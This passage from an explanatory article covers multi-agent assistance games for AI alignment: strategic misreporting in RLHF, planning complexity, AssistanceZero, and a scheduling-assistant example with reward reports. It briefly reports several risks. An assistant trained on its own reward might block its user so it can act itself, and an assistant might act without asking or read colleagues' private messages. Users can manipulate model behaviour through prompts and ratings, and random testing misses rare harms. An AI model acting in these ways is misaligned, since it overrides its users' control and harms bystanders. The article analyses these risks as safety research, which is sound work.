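| Add up the reports | 153 | 117 |
| Use the middle report | 150 | 150 |

Bob's lie no longer works, because Cara's report is the median whether he reports 0.4 or 0. When everyone is honest, using the median loses 3 points. Kleine Buening and colleagues take a median for each feature separately and allow for errors in estimating what each labeler wants. A labeler's possible gain from lying then shrinks as she labels more examples, and the model approaches the best one as labelers and examples both increase. The proof holds only if rewards are weighted sums of known features and the model can adjust each feature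 independently. It is hard to know whether real language models come close to meeting these conditions. Shortening an answer, for example, usually changes what it says, so a model may not be able to adjust length independently.

### Is ordinary RLHF open to manipulation?

Two recent papers seem to disagree about whether labelers have reason to misreport their preferences. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they can, because standard reward modeling works like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. A labeler who wants answer A to win might mark its strongest rival, B, below an answer she likes even less. But Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof, meaning no labeler can gain by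 misreporting, if labelers choose without random error.

The two results assume different uses of the model after training. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that it faces the same mix of two-way choices it was trained on. Each choice is then a separate vote between two options, the kind that Gibbard's theorem permits, and marking B down can't help A in any other choice. They show that the trained model has the same effect on people's welfare as picking a labeler at random for each question and following her choice. A chatbot can give many more than two possible answers, so the Borda analysis seems the safer guide for chatbots. The more reassuring result may fit a system that compares applicants for a kidney two at a time.

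Following a random labeler can still serve people badly. If many people slightly prefer one answer and a few would be badly hurt by it, the majority usually wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large, though it was limited in four sets of real choices about kidneys, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. They also show how to guarantee each person a minimum level of welfare. Among 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers, even a model that maximized total welfare left some worse off than a model that chose at random. Guaranteeing a minimum prevented this but lowered average welfare.

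Honesty is easier to reward when somebody can check the answer later. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, adjust each worker's influence according to past accuracy and prove that truthful feedback is then the best policy. Their main example is traffic reports, which a platform can later compare with data from road sensors, but no such data can show which of two condolence letters is kinder.

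The risk extends beyond paid labelers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that an ordinary user can use prompts and ratings alone to change how a model behaves for everybody.

### What honest comparisons leave out

Even if nobody lies, a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Suppose an assistant can give short or long answers. Sixty users value short answers at 0.6 and long ones at 0.5, while forty value short answers at 0 and long ones at 1. Short answers win the vote by 60 to 40, even though their average value is 0.36 and the average for long answers is 0.70.

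It helps if people are inconsistent. Suppose they choose the answer they prefer 99.3% of the time when the gap in value to them is 1, but only 62% of the time when it is 0.1. Short answers then win about 38% of comparisons, and the vote gives the right result because the choices of people who hardly care mostly cancel out.

Gölz and colleagues turn this into a general limit. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. Let $c$ measure how consistently people choose the answer they like better. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

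$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-c}}{1-e^{-c}}.$$

In the example, where the consistency is $c = 5$, this limit is about 2.5, so some population of users would get only two-fifths of the achievable average. Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head comparisons, reaches the limit. When $c$ is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice the limit. If the trained model must stay close to the original one, as it does in practice, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $c$ or have no bound. These are worst cases, and an average user may do much better.

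Giving different people different answers can soften the limit. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a model that accounts for which groups a user belongs to, and match the limit for every group on a list drawn up in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. When a group's members agree on a favorite, its distortion approaches 1. The approach works for coffee because people can drink different ones, but it would not help with the music in a shared office, where everybody hears the same song.

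### What this model takes as given

Adding people to the game doesn't determine how to weigh their preferences. Ann and Bob's robot makes paperclips or the even split depending on $W$, and their demonstrations give no evidence about which $W$ is right. Adding utilities requires a common scale, so Fickinger and colleagues make each person's utilities in their voting example sum to 1. This gives someone who cares a great deal about the result the same total as someone who hardly minds. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such choices concentrate power in whoever makes them, and leave the question of who should make them to "governance". For a commercial assistant, the developer or the deployer will usually make them, and neither is neutral.

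The choice of labelers has similar effects and is harder to see. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labelers represent the population the model will serve, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that labelers may be inattentive or ideologically motivated, and that a platform's contracts help determine who they are. Even reasonable-looking data cleaning can change the outcome. In experiments in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing the labelers who answered least consistently reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. An assessor should therefore ask a vendor whose labels it collected and whose it discarded.

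The game has no off switch either, so it doesn't settle whose refusal should stop the robot.

People who give no demonstrations don't count. Suppose that Dee, whose θ is 0.1, also depends on the office supplies, but nobody has asked her for a demonstration. The robot watches Ann and Bob, adds up their rewards and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 9 to Dee. With her included, paperclips are worth 117 in total and staples 153, so the robot has made the worst of its three choices even though it maximized its objective. If the modeler lets Dee give a demonstration, she has the same reason to exaggerate as everyone else. If the modeler includes her in $W$ without one, the robot has to guess what she wants. It usually has to do this for bystanders, since a pedestrian has no occasion to show a delivery robot how she would like it to behave.

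## What a wider model costs to solve

Adding Dee, or anyone else, to the office-supplies game also makes the game harder to solve. "Harder" can mean that no solution exists, that one exists but takes too long to compute, or that we can compute one but can't guarantee how well it works. In chess, for example, a best way to play exists, but a computer could never find it by listing every possible game, and a program that has won every game so far may still lose the next.

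Researchers use "tractable" in more than one sense, so an assessor should ask which kind of tractability a paper has shown. Laidlaw and colleagues call assistance games tractable in the sense that a computer can train a useful assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues mean that an algorithm with a proved guarantee finishes in a reasonable time.

### One coordinator for two players

In the two-agent assistance game, both players receive the same reward. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the game either ends or discounts later rewards, some pair of policies has the highest expected total reward. Finding that pair is harder than proving it exists, because the game is a Dec-POMDP, a planning problem for several decision-makers who see different things, and each player's best policy depends on the other's.

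Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the search by imagining a coordinator who plans for both players. They took the idea from control theory, where Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis had developed it in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) for teams of controllers that share some of their information. In the assistance game it works like this:

1. The coordinator sees what both players see, which is the world state and all past actions. It does not see θ.
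2. It gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ.
3. The human looks up her own θ in the rule and acts.
4. The coordinator sees her action, updates its belief about θ and issues the next instructions.

This leaves a single decision-maker with hidden information, so the problem is now a POMDP. Its hidden states are the combinations of a world state and a θ, which number $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$. With 100 world states and 10 values of θ, there are 1,000. (This is Theorem 1 of the 2016 assistance-game paper, a different result from Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper.)

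The method depends on two features of the game. First, θ is the only private information. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state must also include each player's private observations so far, which accumulate every round. Second, the players share a reward, so the coordinator has one number to maximize and neither player has a reason to disobey.

Complexity theory gives a measure of the saving. If the robot could see θ, it would face an ordinary Markov decision process, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With θ hidden, planning over a fixed number of rounds is PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A general Dec-POMDP is worse. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control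 of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first published in 2000) that it is NEXP-complete for two or more decision-makers, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the step up to PSPACE to hidden information, and the further step to NEXP to the lack of a common belief about the state, a belief that the coordinator restores.

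A POMDP is still difficult to solve. If the game has no last round, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan reaches a given expected reward. With discounting, though, a planner can ignore the distant future and still get as close to the best expected reward as it likes. The coordinator also has many rules to choose from, because each rule must specify the human's action for every value of θ. With 5 actions and 10 values of θ, there are $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, possible rules in each round. With 20 values, there are about 95 trillion.

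### Letting the human choose for herself

Nearly all of those rules have the human act foolishly, and a planner can skip them. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that any plan for the robot already specifies how the robot will respond to each human action. A human who knows the state and her own θ can therefore compare her five actions under that plan and take the best. For a given state and robot plan, the planner makes this comparison for each of 10 values of θ, which takes 50 evaluations instead of a search through almost ten million rules.

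Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal, and that the change cuts the time and memory for one step of planning by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$, the number of rules. The proof requires the human to be what they call a full-information agent, who already knows the state and the reward. She must also choose as though she knew how the robot will respond.

They tested the method on a cooking game in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the human wants. With two ingredients, the times were these:

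| Possible recipes | Standard method | Malik and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. Adding ingredients slowed both methods more than adding recipes did, because each ingredient gives both players another action. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

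The method can also plan for a human who makes mistakes, as long as the planner has an accurate model of how her choices depend on the value of each action to her. The error-prone user in the off-switch game, who errs less when more is at stake, meets this condition. A real user may not choose as the model predicts. In simulations with four recipes, the human and robot made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human chose actions that would teach the robot. When she cooked as though alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40% if she was not. Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs that real people do teach, but they call their pilot study very preliminary.

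Even two perfect players can fail if there is more than one optimal pair of policies. Suppose either of two gestures could mean "soup", with the other meaning "sandwich". Either convention works, but if the human adopts one and the robot the other, they will make the wrong dish every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this problem to later work. The coordinator finds a best pair of policies but doesn't guarantee that the human and robot will settle on the same one.

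### More people with the same reward

Suppose three people share the robot, each with five actions and a θ that only she knows, and all of them want the highest total for the group. The coordinator still works, but it now issues three rules. The number of hidden states rises from 1,000 to $100 \times 10^3$, or 100,000. The number of rule combinations rises much faster, from about ten million to $5^{30}$, or roughly $9 \times 10^{20}$.

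Malik and colleagues' shortcut no longer works, because nobody has full information. Ann's best action depends on what Bob will do, and that depends on his θ, which she doesn't know. So the planner can't find her best action one θ at a time and has to search for three rules that work well together. It could improve one person's rule while holding the others fixed, but this can get stuck at a combination that it could improve only by changing more than one rule at once.

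The problem becomes much harder if people keep seeing things that others don't. Suppose Ann gets one of two kinds of private message each day. After ten days there are 1,024 possible histories, and there are $5^{1024}$ possible rules for choosing one of five actions after each history, a number with 716 digits. This problem is the general Dec-POMDP, and a shared goal does not make it easier.

Communication makes the problem easier. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that a channel that makes every observation public turns the problem back into one that a single planner can solve. A shared log could give a team some of this benefit, unless some of what the team sees is confidential, like the salary database in the tests of shared assistants. Partial sharing can also help. Liu (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, gives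 an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. An equilibrium is a set of policies from which nobody gains by departing alone. The algorithm requires that the players share enough information and that their observations reveal enough about the state. Liu describes finding the best plan for a whole team as a more challenging goal.

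A modeler can also save computation by assuming that one person's actions don't affect another's situation or observations. Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), study teams whose members could work out the full state by pooling what they see. For these teams, the planning problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete under this independence assumption, which is still hard but much less so. Giving the team a definite goal does not lower the complexity by itself. The independence assumption is a poor fit for the cases that make a wider model worthwhile, since it excludes those where an assistant harmed bystanders by booking meeting rooms or leaving boxes in doorways.

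### People with different rewards

The coordinator doesn't work when people want different things. A modeler could set it to maximize the total for Ann and Bob, but it would then instruct Bob to give an honest demonstration, and he gains 18 by giving a misleading one. A plan works only if each person is willing to follow their part, so the planner has to look for an equilibrium instead of maximizing the total.

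Part of the method still works. In *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012) use the players' common information to turn a game with asymmetric information into one where everyone has the same information. Under certain conditions, a planner can then work backward from the last round. At each step, though, the planner has to solve a one-round game between players with private information, whereas the coordinator only had to pick the best instruction.

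Different rewards are enough to make the problem hard, even when nothing is hidden. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) proves that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in discounted games where each player's choice depends only on the current state. This means that an equilibrium always exists, but computer scientists doubt that any fast method can always find one. The problem is just as hard if the players take turns, although some turn-taking games with further restrictions on the rewards can be solved in polynomial time.

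Another approach is to let one party commit to a policy first, as a deployer does when it publishes rules that its users then respond to. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, finding the best policy to commit to is NP-hard with three or more players, or with players who have private information, even in a game with one round.

An equilibrium may also fail to exist. When organizations compete through the incentives they give their own staff, their best responses may cycle, as in Myerson's example. Where an equilibrium does exist, it guarantees little about the quality of the outcome. For example, the two firms that both skip a costly safety test are in equilibrium. If the modeler also wants everyone to be honest, Gibbard's theorem leaves few procedures to choose from unless the modeler can restrict the preferences people might have.

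### A bystander who follows a program

Adding a person takes the least computation if she is made part of the environment, as Yang and colleagues did with the bystander in their gridworld. If she can stand on any of 25 squares, the 100 world states become 2,500 and the 1,000 hidden states become 25,000. The user and the robot still share a reward, and both can see where the bystander is, so the coordinator still works, as does the shortcut from Malik and colleagues.

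The model takes little computation to solve because it includes so little. The bystander makes no decisions, and her losses still count only if someone's reward includes them.

If only the robot's reward includes her losses, as in joint empowerment, the problem is harder to solve because the coordinator no longer has a single number to maximize. The modeler can recover a POMDP by assuming that the user also follows a fixed program. This works for any number of people, and the solution is the robot's best response to people whose behavior never changes.

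### AssistanceZero

The largest assistance game that researchers have solved in practice applies the same simplification to the user herself. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, θ is the plan of a house, and there are about $10^{400}$ possible plans. Even Malik and colleagues' exact method would have to evaluate each of them. Laidlaw and colleagues instead fix a model of how the user builds, so the assistant is the only decision-maker, and then look for a good approximate policy.

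The program AssistanceZero uses a neural network to estimate which of 10 types of block the user wants at each of 1,100 positions, so it keeps 11,000 probabilities instead of a list of $10^{400}$ houses. The network also predicts the user's next action. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

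On the same task, the basic version of PPO, a standard training method, built none of the house. The best of several adjusted versions built about 7% of it, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward signal was too noisy. Most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so it learns to place hardly any. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the user from acting so that it can take the actions itself. A change that makes training easier can therefore remove the common payoff that the theorems rely on.

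Sixteen people also tried the assistant. Each built the same house several times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitator 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. This is good evidence that an assistant can be useful even when the number of possible goals is huge, at least when those goals are as regularly structured as houses.

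The results depend on the model of the user, which came from 18 building sessions by five people. Models that assumed a nearly optimal builder predicted real actions poorly and built much faster than people do. The model that Laidlaw and colleagues chose combines imitation with planning. They do not prove how close the assistant comes to optimal, and the game has no off switch, so it does not test deference. AssistanceZero handles a far larger version of the two-agent problem, but the problem still has only one user and one assistant.

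### A guarantee for learning

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop the long building task, which lets them give a proof. In each round of their game, the assistant sees only the human's action, not the current θ, before it responds. With 10 values of θ and 5 actions each, there are $5^{10} \times 5^5$, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. Pairing each assistant policy with the human's best response to it, much as Malik and colleagues did, removes the first factor and leaves 3,125 assistant policies. But that number also grows exponentially with the number of actions, and would be about $10^{26}$ if each player had 20.

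In a small invented example, the human has six possible wishes but only two buttons, and the assistant must settle on one response to each button. Response A satisfies wishes 1 to 4, response B satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and response C satisfies 3, 4 and 6. A planner that starts with the response that satisfies the most wishes picks A, and adding either B or C then brings the total to only five. B and C together satisfy all six. With many buttons and responses, finding the best combination is known to be hard.

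Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best achievable reward unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few computer scientists expect. They also give polynomial-time algorithms whose average shortfall from this share per round shrinks toward zero. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight.

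The guarantee depends on three conditions, which limit how it applies to a product. The assistant must observe the true reward after every round, whereas a real one usually sees a rating or a click. The human must also run a learning algorithm. Finally, the whole sequence of θs must be fixed before play begins, so the preferences may change but not in response to what the players do. If an adversary can choose each θ after seeing the earlier rounds, in some games with five human actions any pair of learners falls short of the benchmark by at least a third of the maximum reward per round, however long they play. An assistant that influences what its user wants would also violate the third condition, although it would not necessarily cause this worst case.

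The result does not widen the model either. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open long tasks in which θ stays the same, and cases where the assistant also has private information, such as the file-deletion assistant that knows what kind of code it has obtained.

### Many agents and many objectives

One recent analysis does add people. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much it costs a group of $N$ agents, human and artificial, to reach approximate agreement on $M$ objectives. Once either number is large enough, some of the cost becomes unavoidable, however capable the agents are. To see why both numbers matter, suppose that every pair of agents has to compare views on every objective. Two agents with one objective need one comparison, while ten agents with 20 objectives need 900. (Nayebi's bound comes from a more general argument than this count.)

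Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable because reaching agreement would take too many resources, and recommends reducing the number of objectives or ranking them. This is a useful warning to anyone who thinks a wider model is always better. But the bound measures the resources needed to reach agreement, and agreement doesn't remove a conflict of interest like the one between Ann and Bob.

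The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2026), adds that when a system can face a very large number of situations, overseers who can sample only some of them will miss rare ones in which the system does great harm. For example, if a harmful situation comes up once in 10,000 cases, 1,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing it. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety, which requires someone to identify them first.

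### The cost of each widening

The table covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, and its complexity results describe the hardest cases. A particular deployment may be much easier to solve, as the Minecraft game was, but anyone who relies on that needs test results to show it, because there is no proof.

| Model | Does a solution exist? | Can a computer find it? | What can anyone guarantee? |
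|---|---|---|---|
| One human, one robot | Yes, a best pair of policies | Yes for small games, as a POMDP | Deference, under the off-switch conditions; 63% of the best reward in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' repeated game |
| The same two players, vastly more goals | Yes | Approximately, with a fixed model of the user | Nothing proved; good results in tests |
| A bystander as a fixed part of the environment | Yes | About as easily as before, with more states | The user's guarantees survive; the bystander gets none |
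| A bystander counted only in the robot's reward | An equilibrium; a best policy if the user is fixed too | As a POMDP only if the user is fixed too | Her losses count, but the robot may bypass the user's veto |
| Several people with one shared reward, each with a private θ | Yes, a best joint plan | As a POMDP with vastly more rules, without Malik and colleagues' shortcut | The best total, if everyone follows the plan |
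| The same people, who also keep seeing different things | Yes | NEXP-complete, unless they share what they see | The best total, if anyone can find the plan and everyone follows it |
| People with different rewards | Usually an equilibrium, but not always between competing organizations | PPAD-complete even when everyone sees the state | Nobody gains by departing alone; the result may be bad for all |
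| Many agents who must agree on many objectives | Approximate agreement, under Nayebi's assumptions | At a cost that becomes unavoidable as agents or objectives multiply | Agreement, which does not settle conflicts of interest |

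## Choosing where the model ends and saying so

Each of these models leaves somebody out, and those that include the most people tend to be the hardest to solve. A modeler therefore has to set a boundary, and anyone who relies on the result needs to know where it is. Andrus and colleagues call this boundary the model's "bounding box". They want AI researchers to learn how to draw one and explain it to the people who will live with the technology.

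Yang and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. The case is convenient because the whole problem fits in a small table.

### Whether to build it at all

Selbst and colleagues recommend checking for their five traps in reverse order. A designer who starts from the software and keeps adding social context may end up with a good model, but she never has to ask whether anyone needs the software. Reworded for the scheduling assistant, the questions are these:

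1. **Is an assistant the right answer?** The office might do better to cancel bookings when nobody turns up, or to rent another room. (This checks for solutionism.)
2. **Will the problem stay the same once the assistant arrives?** Colleagues who notice rooms disappearing may start booking rooms they don't need. A trial on one floor would help to show whether they do. (Ripple effects.)
3. **Can its objective express what people there mean by fair use of the rooms?** They may care about who asked first, or about having someone to complain to. A count of hours booked captures neither. (Formalism.)
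4. **Does the model fit this office?** The number of rooms matters, and so does the way people already share them. (Portability.)
5. **Does it include the people and the decision that matter?** What affects the other teams is which rooms are free at ten o'clock, not which bookings the assistant suggested. (Framing.)

For the pretrial risk score, Selbst and colleagues would first ask whether any score is appropriate when the goal is to jail fewer people before trial. A county could instead release people charged with nonviolent crimes by default, and then it might not need a score.

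Andrus and colleagues recommend the same order for AI safety but call it only a first step. This order saves effort because a "no" to the first question makes the other four unnecessary. But the first question is hard to answer on its own. Whether the assistant improves on the present booking system depends partly on how colleagues react to it, which is the second question, so an assessor will probably go through the list more than once.

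Selbst and colleagues accept that a designer may reasonably go ahead without passing all five checks, as long as the documentation reports what each check found and presents the results as limits on the work.

### The smallest acceptable frame

Selbst and colleagues recommend, as a compromise, a frame with at least one technical element and one social element, such as an institution, a legal requirement or something a person might do. They also want the designer to say which parts of the system the guarantee covers.

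The minimum of one technical element and one social one is easy to meet. A model of an assistant and its manager meets it, yet leaves out everybody who can't find a room. The social element has to be one that could change the answer, so for a claim about the whole office, the manager alone isn't enough. Saying what the guarantee covers is the more useful half of the compromise, because a vendor who writes "this covers the assistant and its user" also tells the buyer that it doesn't cover the user's colleagues.

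Selbst and colleagues describe two cases in which more modeling won't help. In the first, people still disagree about what fairness means, or its meaning keeps shifting. A model needs a fixed definition, and anyone who writes one into software takes a side. In the second, an adequate model would be too complex to compute or would need information that nobody can collect. They argue that approximations are then as likely to make things worse as better, and that people should strongly resist introducing the technology.

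This advice is sound for decisions about jailing people but too strict as a general rule. A particular office may be much easier to model than the hardest cases. Nobody has a complete model of the present booking system either, so a fair comparison is between two partly understood arrangements. An institution can sometimes limit a harm without anyone solving the wider model.

### One room or two

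Suppose the assistant can hold no rooms, one room or two for the manager. The first is worth 6 to her and the second only 2, because she seldom needs both. In a crowded office, each room it holds costs her colleagues 3 between them. In an office with spare rooms, it costs them 1. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Rooms held | Manager | Colleagues, crowded office | Total, crowded office | Colleagues, spare rooms | Total, spare rooms |
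|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | −3 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | −6 | 2 | −2 | 6 |

In the crowded office, an assistant built on the two-agent model holds two rooms, which gives the manager 8 but everyone together only 2. Asking her first doesn't change the result, because the second room is worth 2 to her and she would approve it. An assistant that also counts her colleagues' losses holds one room, which raises the total to 3.

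A house rule of one room per person gives the same result. The assistant looks for the manager's best option among those the rule allows, and its objective doesn't have to include her colleagues. The problem stays as easy to solve as before. The rule also preserves the common payoff that the off-switch theorem relies on, because it removes an option without changing what the assistant is trying to achieve. An assistant that added up everyone's payoffs would no longer share the manager's payoff, and might release a room without asking her when she wanted to keep it.

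Whoever wrote the rule still had to think about the colleagues, and judged that a second room would inconvenience them more than it would benefit the person holding it. The assistant can rely on that judgment only where it is true.

It is false in the office with spare rooms, where two rooms are best, with a total of 6, and the rule reduces the total to 5. The two-agent model gives the right answer here even though it still ignores the colleagues. Leaving them out matters only when their losses are large enough to change which choice is best.

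Both mistakes reduce the total by 1, but the loss falls on different people. When the assistant takes a second room in the crowded office, the colleagues lose an extra 3. When the rule forbids a second room in the other office, the manager misses out on a room worth 2 to her. A booking charge equal to the colleagues' loss would work in both offices, because she would want one room at a charge of 3 each and two at a charge of 1 each. But someone would have to set the charge separately for each office.

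The rule can also stop fitting an office over time. If every manager gets an assistant and each assistant holds a room, the few rooms left become more valuable to everybody else. Once the loss to others from holding a room exceeds 6, even one held room is too many.

### How much accuracy the boundary needs

Holding a first room is worthwhile if the colleagues lose less than 6 per room held, and a second if they lose less than 2. One room is therefore the right number for any loss per room between 2 and 6. The office only needs to know that the loss is in that range, not that it is exactly 3.

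Colleagues who are asked for a figure have a reason to exaggerate it. In the office with spare rooms, if they claimed 3 when the true figure is 1, the assistant would hold one room instead of two. Counting how often teams fail to find a room is harder to manipulate, though people could still inflate the count by looking for rooms they don't need.

The same arithmetic helps a modeler decide who else belongs in the model. In the crowded office, one room beats two by 1 and beats none by 3. If the cleaners lose 0.1 for each room in use, including them can't change the choice. Including visiting clients could change it if they gained more than 1 from the second room, and so could including neighbors who lost more than 3 from the first. A modeler can reasonably stop adding people once she has looked for others who might change the decision and found none likely to.

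This test works for costs that people are willing to trade against benefits, but not for wrongs. If the assistant finds free rooms by reading colleagues' private messages, the office can't excuse that by saying that the best number of rooms is still one.

### A limits statement

For the crowded office, a statement of limits might read as follows:

> This assistant books meeting rooms for one manager in the Mill Street office. It may hold only one room for her at a time, a limit the booking system enforces and neither she nor the assistant can lift. The assistant asks her before it books a room and cancels when she tells it to. The vendor tested this with one person giving instructions, but nobody has tested it with two people giving conflicting ones. The assistant's objective does not include her colleagues. The one-room limit protects them, on the assumption that a second room would harm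 them more than it would help her. The facilities team checked this in March by counting how often teams failed to find a room. The assumption would be wrong in an office with spare rooms, and if more managers get assistants, one room each may be too many. Every booking shows that an assistant made it, and anyone in the office can ask the facilities team to release a room. The team reviews the limit every six months, and sooner if another manager gets an assistant or three people complain in a month.

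The statement makes one claim about the manager and a different one about her colleagues. A buyer who read only "the assistant always asks first" could easily take that as reassurance for everyone. The statement also includes the condition that would make the one-room limit wrong, which a phrase like "for office use" would not.

The vendor and the office need each other to write the full statement, because the vendor doesn't know how scarce rooms are on Mill Street and the office doesn't know how the vendor ran its tests. Publishing the statement doesn't give anyone a room, and a company that discovers a serious harm to outsiders and only adds it to the list of limits hasn't dealt with the harm.

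### Signs that the boundary is in the wrong place

Complaints from people who don't use the system are the most obvious sign. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) mentions the congested roads of Los Gatos, California. Drivers caused the jams directly, and routing algorithms caused them indirectly by predicting a short cut that stopped working once many cars took it. Each driver may have received a reasonable suggestion, but residents of those roads had to put up with the traffic whether or not they used a navigation app.

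A complaint doesn't prove that the boundary is wrong, since the person complaining may have lost an unfair advantage. A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence that the boundary is right, because people can't report the assistant's effects if they don't know it exists. A colleague who finds every room taken, for example, may have no idea that software booked them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 widely used AI agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI.

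A second warning sign is a metric that measures a recommendation when the harm depends on a decision. The pretrial guarantee had this fault because it left out the judge. Gilbert and colleagues cite a medical case in which doctors were more likely to defer to an algorithm's incorrect recommendation if it came with a paragraph of reasoning. Adding that paragraph doesn't change the algorithm's accuracy, but it can change what happens to patients. For the scheduling assistant, the share of suggestions that the manager accepts is a poor measure. It would be better to count how many of the rooms she held she used, and how many teams went without one.

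People may also change their behavior to cope with the system. Selbst and colleagues note that one risk score relied partly on a questionnaire asking how many of a person's friends had been arrested, and that people under arrest might well lie. Similarly, office workers may fill a calendar with meetings they book just in case. The model then misrepresents demand, partly because of how people responded to the assistant.

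Sometimes people use a new technology to further a dispute they were already having. Selbst and colleagues describe a study by the sociologist Steve Barley of two otherwise identical hospitals that acquired CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians made the scanners part of an existing struggle over who could operate them and interpret the results. Similarly, if managers start arguing about who is senior enough to have an assistant, they are arguing about status, and no estimate of room costs will settle the dispute.

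### Reward reports

Gilbert and colleagues designed the reward report, a document for recording choices like these and revising them over time. Four of the five authors had also worked on the paper by Andrus and colleagues that called for researchers to explain their bounding boxes. A reward report describes what a system is optimizing, why its designers chose that objective and what they have learned since releasing it. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a reward, but Gilbert and colleagues intend it for any system that its makers keep updating with new data.

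The template has six parts: basic details, the purpose of the optimization, the system's relations with institutions, its technical implementation, its evaluation, and its maintenance. Several of the questions deal directly with the boundary of the model. These are some of them, with possible answers for the scheduling assistant:

| What the report asks for | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Performance metrics, which guide the system | Meetings for which the manager needed a room and got one |
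| Oversight metrics, which people watch but leave out of the reward | How often other teams fail to find a room |
| Affected parties whose interests are out of scope | Her colleagues, apart from the one-room limit |
| Effects left outside the model | Colleagues booking earlier or more often |
| Events that trigger a review | Another manager gets an assistant |
| Changelog | "June: limit kept at one room after a new team moved in" |

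The oversight metric is especially useful for a two-agent system because the office can watch what happens to the colleagues without adding their losses to the assistant's reward. The manager and the assistant therefore still share a payoff. If the metric gets worse, a person can change the rule.

Gilbert and colleagues don't expect designers to foresee every change a system will cause in the world around it. They call changes beyond what the designers specified *exogenous feedback* and consider some of it unavoidable, so the report needs a changelog. Most documentation for AI models lacks one. According to Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation*, people fill in model cards and datasheets (standard summaries of a model or its training data) when they create the model or dataset, but tend not to update them as it becomes part of a changing system.

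Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with feedback from its users. They worked with its designers to draw up a reward report with questions about how often Meta will retrain the model, what outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who can veto its public operation. The example shows that the template suits a chatbot, but not that filling it in prevents harm. Testing that would require comparing systems that have reward reports with similar ones that don't.

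There is some evidence of uptake since then, mostly in teaching and research. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face covers reward reports in its course on reinforcement learning. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) and its successor by Staufer and colleagues both list them among existing forms of documentation. The project's website, Reward Reports, offers a template and invites contributions, but acknowledges that many questions remain about where the framework applies. This uptake falls far short of what an earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), proposed. It suggested that reward reports should eventually form part of a procedure for certifying systems in particular domains, and that the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST could refer to them.

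### What developers disclose about deployment

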